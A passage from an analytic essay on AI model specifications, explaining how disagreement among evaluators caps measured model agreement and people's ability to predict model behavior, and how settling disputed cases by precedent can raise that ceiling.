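| Three judging OpenAI models (Zhang and colleagues) | 28% | 86% |
| Five on a rule that splits them 85% of the time (He and colleagues) | 34–51% | 66–83% |

A model that agrees with evaluators 86 percent of the time may therefore be nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on how often the evaluators agree with each other.

The same arithmetic limits how well people can predict the model's behavior from the text. If two readers interpret the specification differently in 20 percent of cases, and each expects the model to follow her own interpretation, their predictions can be right at most 90 percent of the time on average. This limit doesn't apply to someone who has watched the model work, and a user can often ask the model and see how it responds.

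A high ceiling doesn't prove that the specification is clear. Models that learned from similar data may misread it in the same way, and a developer could raise the ceiling by choosing evaluators who think alike. This is the main reason to use human evaluators as well as models from several companies.

The legitimate way to raise the ceiling on predictability is to settle the points on which readers disagree. If a decided case about deliberate omissions cut the evaluators' disagreement from 20 to 12 percent, the ceiling would rise from 90 to 94 percent. But a new precedent can also start new arguments about how far it reaches, as the economic loss rule did. A developer can show a proposed precedent to its evaluators first and leave it out if they remain as divided as before.
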